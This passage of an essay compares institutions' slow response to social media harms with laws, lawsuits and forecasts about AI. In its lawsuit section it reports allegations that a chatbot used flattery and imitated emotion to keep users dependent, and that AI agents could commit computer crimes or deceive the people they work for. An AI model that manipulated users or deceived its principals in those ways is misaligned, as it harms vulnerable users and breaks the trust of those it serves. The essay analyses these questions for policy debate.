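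Spending totals are weak evidence of influence. Companies lobby harder when a law threatens them, so high spending can result from regulation as well as delay it. Spending is also a poor measure of how much Meta cares, since its record US lobbying bill came to less than four hours of its profit. A clause that a company drafted and a legislature adopted would be better evidence, but lobbying disclosures don't record such clauses.

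### Evidence, doubt and habit

Companies' control of the evidence delayed the point at which institutions could start to respond. Meta completed an experiment on leaving Facebook in 2020, but the public learned of it in November 2025, through a lawsuit. Control of the evidence explains less of the delay over scam advertisements. Meta had to send the European Commission a risk assessment every year, and the Commission also drew on public evidence and on complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The Commission still took two years and seven months to reach a preliminary finding.

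Uncertainty about harm does not appear to be the main cause of delay, because governments were not quickest to act where the harm was clearest. Calls to kill Muslims in Myanmar were obviously dangerous, yet Myanmar has the longest open lag in the table. Australia acted while the effect of social media on teenage mental health was still disputed. Uncertainty did give Britain a reason for caution in 2019, when its Chief Medical Officer found the research on teenagers too weak to guide policy.

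Users' attachment to the apps partly explains why rules had less effect than intended. Australian children kept their accounts or borrowed other people's, and the American students in Leonardo Bursztyn's study wanted to be paid to quit on their own. This attachment explains much less about why legislatures were slow. In polling cited by CSIS, 53 percent of social media users thought it had a negative effect on people like them, and nine in ten of the parents who answered Britain's consultation supported a ban.

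Another explanation is the number of people who can stop a rule. Australia's government, with the opposition's support, was able to pass the age limit in a week, and challengers failed to get it suspended. California's legislature passed its design code unanimously, but courts still block parts of it four years later. Britain is again an exception, because its law was the slowest in the table even though no court could block it. Changes of prime minister and Ofcom's long consultations probably explain more of the delay there.

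None of these explanations accounts for every case in the table. Disputes over speech and the number of possible vetoes best explain the timing of American legislation, while weak investigative powers best explain the slow cases in Brussels and Australia. The evidence that lobbying changed the timing is weaker than one might expect from the spending figures.

### The case for having waited

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, disputes the assumption behind all of this, that the delays were mistakes. *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* argues that people who wish Congress had acted earlier don't agree on what it should have done. Some want platforms to remove more content, and others want them to remove less. Banning targeted advertising would protect privacy but might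 lead to subscription fees, and keeping children off the apps would also cut them off from friends and communities. ITIF doubts that policymakers could have settled these questions 20 years ago, when they knew less, if they can't settle them now.

ITIF also argues that laws have unintended effects, such as the effect of rules against online trafficking on sex workers. It says companies have learned from their mistakes on content moderation and children's safety. It wants governments to start from a specific harm the market can't deal with, but it concedes that Congress should have passed a national privacy law years ago.

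The record supports much of this. A law written for the feeds of 2012 would soon have been out of date, and requiring chronological feeds would apparently have done little to reduce political hostility.

But hasty laws did not always do the damage critics predicted. Critics expected Germany's law, for example, to make YouTube and Twitter delete whatever drew a complaint, and it did not. Companies could also easily reverse the improvements they had made voluntarily, as Meta did when it cut moderation in 2025.

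ITIF's argument is weakest for Myanmar. Facebook's own rules already banned the posts, so there was no goal left to agree on, and enforcing those rules would have cost the company very little. Holding off on regulation is also worthwhile only if lawmakers learn something in the meantime. Congress could have required companies to share their experiments on users' well-being without deciding whether Instagram harms teenagers, and it would have had much better evidence when it debated what to do about the feeds.

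## Whether the record predicts the response to AI

In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing on AI by saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the risks became real. Some people expect the same institutions to fail again, this time with a technology that changes faster. Others expect them to do better because they now have laws, trained staff and the memory of that failure. Sceptics doubt that the response to one technology is much evidence of how institutions will respond to the next.

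### "First contact"

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin, an inventor of endless scrolling, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for less manipulative products. In a March 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*, they described social media as humanity's first contact with AI, because recommender systems chose what billions of people saw. They counted chatbots and image generators as the second. Later that month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that "humanity lost" the first encounter.

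Harris and Raskin also think that feeds became hard to regulate once newspapers, businesses and election campaigns depended on them. A company that stopped competing for attention would lose users to one that didn't, and a politician who left the platforms would lose voters. On this view, rules have to be in place before that dependence develops. The European cases fit this view well, since TikTok gave up its new rewards scheme within days but still has endless scrolling.

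In *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders list five features of social media that harmed society and that they expect AI to share: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopoly. Most people have learned to scroll past the advertisements in search results, but they will find it much harder to tell whether a chatbot recommends a toaster because the product is good or because the manufacturer paid. An assistant that has learned the details of someone's life will also be hard to leave, much as Facebook is for people whose friends all use it.

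At the time, the leading AI companies relied mostly on subscriptions, unlike social media companies, as *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) also noted. The difference has since narrowed. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, which would be labelled and kept separate from the answers. Schneier and Sanders were right about the business model, but they feared hidden recommendations rather than labelled advertisements.

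Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier call leaving social media unregulated the biggest mistake made with it. They insist that "it's not too late" for AI, so they are warning of failure rather than predicting it. But in 2024 they saw little sign that the United States would move faster this time.

The argument from speed is that institutions will fall further behind on AI than they did on social media. They took most of a decade or more to respond to social media, which mainly rearranged what people posted, and AI is spreading faster and can do more. Vykhrest, who used to work on safety at TikTok, points out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Instagram took slightly longer than that to reach one million.

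### The lags beside AI forecasts

How far institutions fall behind depends on how fast AI improves. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. On 10 November 2026, it moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", probably in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

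Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4 percent even in their most aggressive model.

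Comparing the response to AI with the response to social media requires a date for the first credible warning about advanced AI. One candidate is May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. Counting from then, a binding AI rule that took as long as each of these social media rules would arrive on the following dates.

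| Lag to a binding rule | Same lag counted from May 2023 |
|---|---|
| Australia's age limit, 4 years 3 months | August 2027 |
| Meta's American settlement, 4 years 11 months | April 2028 |
| Britain's duties towards children, 6 years 6 months | November 2029 |

If the forecasters are right, even a government that moved as fast as Australia's would bring in a rule only in the year AI research becomes automated. A year after Australia's rule took effect, no platform had paid a fine. A response on that timetable might still reduce harms that build up slowly, but it would come too late to affect how companies built the AI systems involved.

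The forecast assumes, though, that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and Lifland and colleagues urge companies and governments to slow it down. They are therefore estimating when this AI would arrive if institutions did not intervene. Their estimate shows how little time institutions may have, but it isn't evidence that institutions will fail to act in that time.

The forecasts have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model. Two months later, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The November forecast then moved the dates earlier. The group published it quickly and warned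 of possible modelling errors. It also depends heavily on METR's figure for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3. At 1.3, AI's share of the acceleration would be a speed-up of only about 1.2.

If the forecasts are wrong and AI of this kind arrives in 2035, even a lag as long as Britain's would leave more than five years to enforce a rule, find its faults and correct them. The argument that institutions are too slow would then be much weaker. Two weaknesses in the record would remain regardless of the date. Most of the social media rules have not produced a measured change for users, and nearly all of them came after the harm. Chatbots are also already accused of harming people, so a slow response could allow more harm whatever happens in 2027.

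### What lawmakers have done about AI

People who expect institutions to adapt point out that Britain, Australia and the EU now have the regulators they had to build up for social media, and that courts have worked out how a plaintiff can blame a product's design. Vykhrest hopes that AI companies and regulators can reuse two decades of work on platform safety, though she thinks this will take much closer cooperation between the two fields. The law professor Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell in June 2026, is more confident about institutions in general. He writes that "we have seen a lot and survived a lot" and doesn't expect AI to be an exception. He argues that the burden of proof lies with those who say it will be unlike every earlier technology.

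AI laws already give this view a test. The table lists some of the main ones, each with a plausible starting date.

| Rule | Starting date | Binding from | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose AI models | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months |
| EU ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent | Scandal over images made by Grok, January 2026 | December 2026 | 11 months |
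| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | Commission's proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | More than 6½ years |
| California's law on the most advanced models | Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| California's law on companion chatbots | Lawsuit over a teenager's death, October 2024 | January 2026 | 1 year 2 months |

Most of these lags are much shorter than those for social media. The companion chatbot law is the closest comparison because it responds to a similar harm. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a character on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October, and California's law was in force 14 months later. Britain's law took six and a half years to come into force after Ian Russell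 told the public about his daughter Molly's death.

The California law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, he said that both social media and chatbots can endanger children if nobody sets limits. His statement is some evidence that experience with social media influenced the law, though politicians' stated reasons may not be their real ones.

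California's law on the most advanced models is a weaker example. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed this one in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing whistleblowers. Its heaviest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than a day's revenue for a company of that size. Like the Digital Services Act, the law relies largely on companies' accounts of their own risks. Meta produced four such accounts under that act, and its scam problem persisted throughout.

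The EU's AI Act shows that a law can be proposed early and still take effect late. The European Commission's 2021 proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, sorted uses of AI by risk. Governments and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The final text appeared in July 2024. Bans on practices such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour, took effect in February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

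The duties for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit, were due to take effect in August 2026. Companies needed technical standards that explained how to comply. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* shows that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these in May 2023, and that the bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard. In mid-2026 the EU postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

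Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that Brussels only gained time with the delay. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real." Someone who wants stricter rules could make the same complaint. Australia had a similar difficulty with age checks.

But the amendment that delayed these duties also added a ban on AI that produces sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse. The ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The United States was also fairly quick to legislate on fake nude images.

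All these lags also run only until a rule becomes binding. With social media, the longest delays often came later, in enforcement and in any effect on users. The AI record is therefore better so far on making binding rules, which is the easier part of the task.

### Lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Courts have also moved faster. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Megan Garcia's claims against Character.AI proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment. In November 2025 the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Because Garcia's case settled, it produced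 no appeals court ruling for other courts to follow.

Character.AI was bankrupt by October 2026, after several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and serious trouble earning money (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). We can't tell from this how much the lawsuits contributed, but the case does show a limit of liability law. Meta can pay $12 billion and keep operating under a court's supervision, but a small company may have little left to compensate the people it harmed, and its users may move to a competitor.

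OpenAI is a larger target. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued the company in August 2025, and it introduced parental controls the next month. CBS News reports in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* that another mother alleges the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide.

State governments followed, with Florida suing OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states filing coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, show how closely these suits follow the ones against Meta. The states accuse OpenAI of falsely telling parents and the public that its products were safe, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also claim that OpenAI used flattery and imitated emotion in its chatbot to keep people talking and make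 them dependent, much as the suits against Meta claimed that it used endless scrolling to keep people on its platforms.

The first of these state suits came three years and seven months after ChatGPT's release, whereas the states' joint case against Meta came 13 years after Instagram launched. Lawyers could move faster because they already had the arguments. By the time the eight states sued in October, Meta's August settlement had also shown how much such arguments could be worth in a settlement.

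Some of the claims go beyond anything in the social media cases. The states warn that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could commit computer crimes or deceive the people they work for. They cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such agents. If a court accepts that claim, consumer-protection law could apply to how a laboratory runs its experiments. It is too early to know whether any court will accept it, and all of these claims remain allegations.

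Section 230 may also matter less for AI. It protects a company from liability for what someone else wrote, but a chatbot composes its own answers. During the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would fall outside the protection. His remark was not a ruling, and AI companies can still invoke the First Amendment, but they start with less legal protection than Facebook had.

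Lawsuits still come after the injury, so they work for a product that harms some users and that its maker can then fix. A settlement is no use after an accident so large that no one could compensate the victims.

### Attempts to override state laws

There have also been efforts to undo AI regulation. In the United States, states have passed most of the binding rules, and technology companies and many Republicans want to replace them with one national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were already promoting new wording to block state enforcement that November. In December Donald Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

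Later drafts offer something in return for overriding state laws. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call (2026), in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A safety group objected that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

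That draft could greatly help or greatly set back adaptation to AI, depending on what Congress keeps. A power to stop a dangerous model before its release would go further than any power the United States has over a social media feed, and it would suit irreversible harms. But the Senate was still negotiating three years and four months after Blumenthal's hearing, and Congress has debated a duty of care for social media since February 2022 without passing one. If Congress keeps the part of the draft that cancels state laws and drops the rest, as the House dropped the duty of care from its children's safety bill, it will have removed much of the adaptation described above.

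### How far the two technologies are alike

The sceptical reading rests on three weaknesses in the comparison. First, social media is a single case. Second, researchers still dispute how much harm it did, and if Candice Odgers is right that the effects on teenagers' mental health are small, the slow response was no great failure. Third, much of the American delay came from law about speech, which may have little bearing on AI systems that screen job applicants or attack computer networks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions more generally whether AI belongs in the same category as earlier technologies, which helped people think and act, since AI can increasingly do both by itself.

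Appel, a communication researcher then at Stanford, compared chatbots with social media feature by feature. Both record what users do, adapt to them, set limits on acceptable content and don't show how their decisions are made. But a chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, answers when asked instead of supplying material endlessly, and filters its output before the user sees it. Appel concludes that, for regulation, these are mostly differences of degree. Her conclusion is convincing for chatbots, but her paper is about content moderation and doesn't cover AI that writes software or controls machinery.

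Much of AI's use will be in sectors that already have regulators, which should make adaptation easier. American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse someone credit, whatever software they used, and medical regulators examine devices before doctors can use them. No American regulator had a similar role over Facebook's feed. But the EU has postponed the part of the AI Act that covers high-risk uses in such areas, so existing regulators don't guarantee quick rules.

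Alarm about AI has also come earlier. When Aela Callan took her concerns about Myanmar to Facebook in 2013, most Americans admired technology companies. The heads of the leading AI companies signed a warning about extinction in 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. An early warning gives legislators more time, provided it is about the right danger. Most of the lawsuits so far concern a different harm, chatbots that flatter and encourage vulnerable users.

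The record gives little support to the argument, often made, that AI should be easier to supervise because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. A handful of companies also ran the main social media platforms, and their size helped them pay for lobbyists and long court cases. AI is harder to contain in one respect, because some developers let anyone download their models. No one can recall a model from thousands of private computers, whereas a regulator can order Meta to change Instagram's feed for everybody.

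Military value is probably the difference most likely to slow governments down. Advanced AI could help a state attack networks, design weapons and analyse intelligence, whereas armies had no need for Instagram's ranking formula. A government may fear that if it restrains its own companies, a rival will overtake it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls good governance urgent, but also insists that the West must not slow its defensive work while its adversaries speed up their offensive work. Military value could also make governments pay attention sooner, because it gives security agencies a reason to take an interest in AI that they never had with teenagers' social media feeds.

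Irreversible harm poses the hardest problem for any comparison. Almost every response to social media came after people had been hurt. The main exception was the response to TikTok Lite, where a duty to assess risks before launch already applied. The record therefore contains very little evidence about whether institutions can prevent a kind of disaster that has never happened, though the little there is suggests that they must already have the power to intervene when the risk appears.

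### Narayanan and Kapoor, and their critics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI's effects on society will come slowly, so they would not expect a slow government response to be fatal. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* extends this view even to AI that improves itself, because many of the limits on what such a system can do lie outside it and a better design would not remove them.

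Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, as an example of how badly people predict a technology's social effects. The forecast covered the years up to 2026. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. His errors should also make people cautious about predicting society's response to AI from its response to Facebook.

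Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", because the limits on AI hold only if people maintain them, for instance by refusing to let an unreliable system make medical decisions. Ohm, who is otherwise sympathetic, thinks they rely too heavily on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm. He thinks the danger stems from a small number of investors profiting from AI, which will make its most lucrative uses politically difficult to stop. Facebook's history partly supports him. Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend a fix for harmful posts if it greatly reduced interaction, although the company also delayed fixes that had no downside for it.

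*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the evidence that AI is being adopted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited a survey finding that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, and suggested that AI might be spreading more slowly than personal computers did. The essay argues that a survey of adults leaves out businesses that build AI into their software, and that the better comparisons are social media, search and smartphones, which spread within years rather than decades. It adds that slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted".

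In the essay, this is a point against calling AI normal. But whether governments respond in time depends on their institutions, and the same Congress, courts and Commission will deal with AI. Their slowness over social media is therefore relevant even if AI itself is unlike anything before it.

The most important disagreement for timing is over where AI first becomes dangerous. If it has to spread through hospitals, banks and ministries, people at each of them can stop it. In the AI Futures Project's forecast, the first organisation to depend on a superhuman AI researcher is the company that built it. That company needs no customer's approval, and there may be no outside regulator overseeing it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a laboratory's automated research would still meet limits in the outside world before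 it could have much effect there. The social media record can't settle this disagreement, because a feed affects nobody until people use it.

### How much one case should change a forecast

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the comparison. The numbers are invented. Someone starts at even odds on whether institutions will adapt to AI in time. They judge that a record as poor as social media's had a 0.2 chance of occurring if institutions are the kind that adapt in time, and a 0.6 chance if they are not. By Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a belief in the light of evidence, the new belief is:

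(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

Their belief in timely adaptation halves, from 50 to 25 percent.

Now suppose they see only a half chance that the social media case transfers to AI. If it doesn't, the record is equally likely either way, say 0.4, and provides no information. The two likelihoods become averages:

- if institutions adapt in time: (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.3
- if they do not: (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5

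The new belief is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5 percent, so the same evidence now moves them half as far. With these figures the relationship is linear.

| Chance that the case transfers | Belief in timely adaptation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 43.75% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 31.25% |
| 100% | 25% |

The chance of transfer limits how much evidence about social media can change beliefs about AI. Suppose a record this bad could never occur if institutions adapt in time, so that the 0.2 becomes zero. If transfer were certain, belief in adaptation would fall to zero. If the chance of transfer were one half, belief would fall only to about 29 percent. More evidence of Meta's failures could not lower it further unless it also showed that AI is a similar case. People who agree on every fact about social media can therefore still disagree widely about AI if they disagree about the chance of transfer.

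The social media cases also amount to little more than one piece of evidence, because they involve mostly the same few companies in the same years, and governments copied each other's laws. Counting each country or law separately would greatly overstate the evidence. Starting from 50 percent, two independent cases as unfavourable as the social media record would lower the probability that institutions adapt to AI in time to 10 percent, and eleven would lower it to about one in 177,000.

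Institutions can also learn from failure. If Congress and the state legislatures are embarrassed by how they handled social media, they could be more likely to do better with AI. The speed of California's chatbot law and of the suits against OpenAI suggests some learning of this kind. Suppose responses that quick are twice as likely if institutions will adapt in time as if they won't. Someone who put the chance of timely adaptation at 37.5 percent would then raise it to about 55 percent, slightly above their original estimate. That ratio may be too high, because passing a law and filing a suit are much easier than reducing a harm.

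The chance of transfer may also differ between uses of AI. Companion chatbots closely resemble social media, with many of the same young users, similar complaints and some of the same companies, so 90 percent might be reasonable. On the original figures, that gives a belief in timely adaptation of 27.5 percent, before counting the newer laws and lawsuits. For an AI that automates research inside a laboratory, 20 percent might be closer, which gives 45 percent. This result is higher only because social media provides little evidence about laboratory research and the estimate started at even odds, so it is no reason to worry less about that use.
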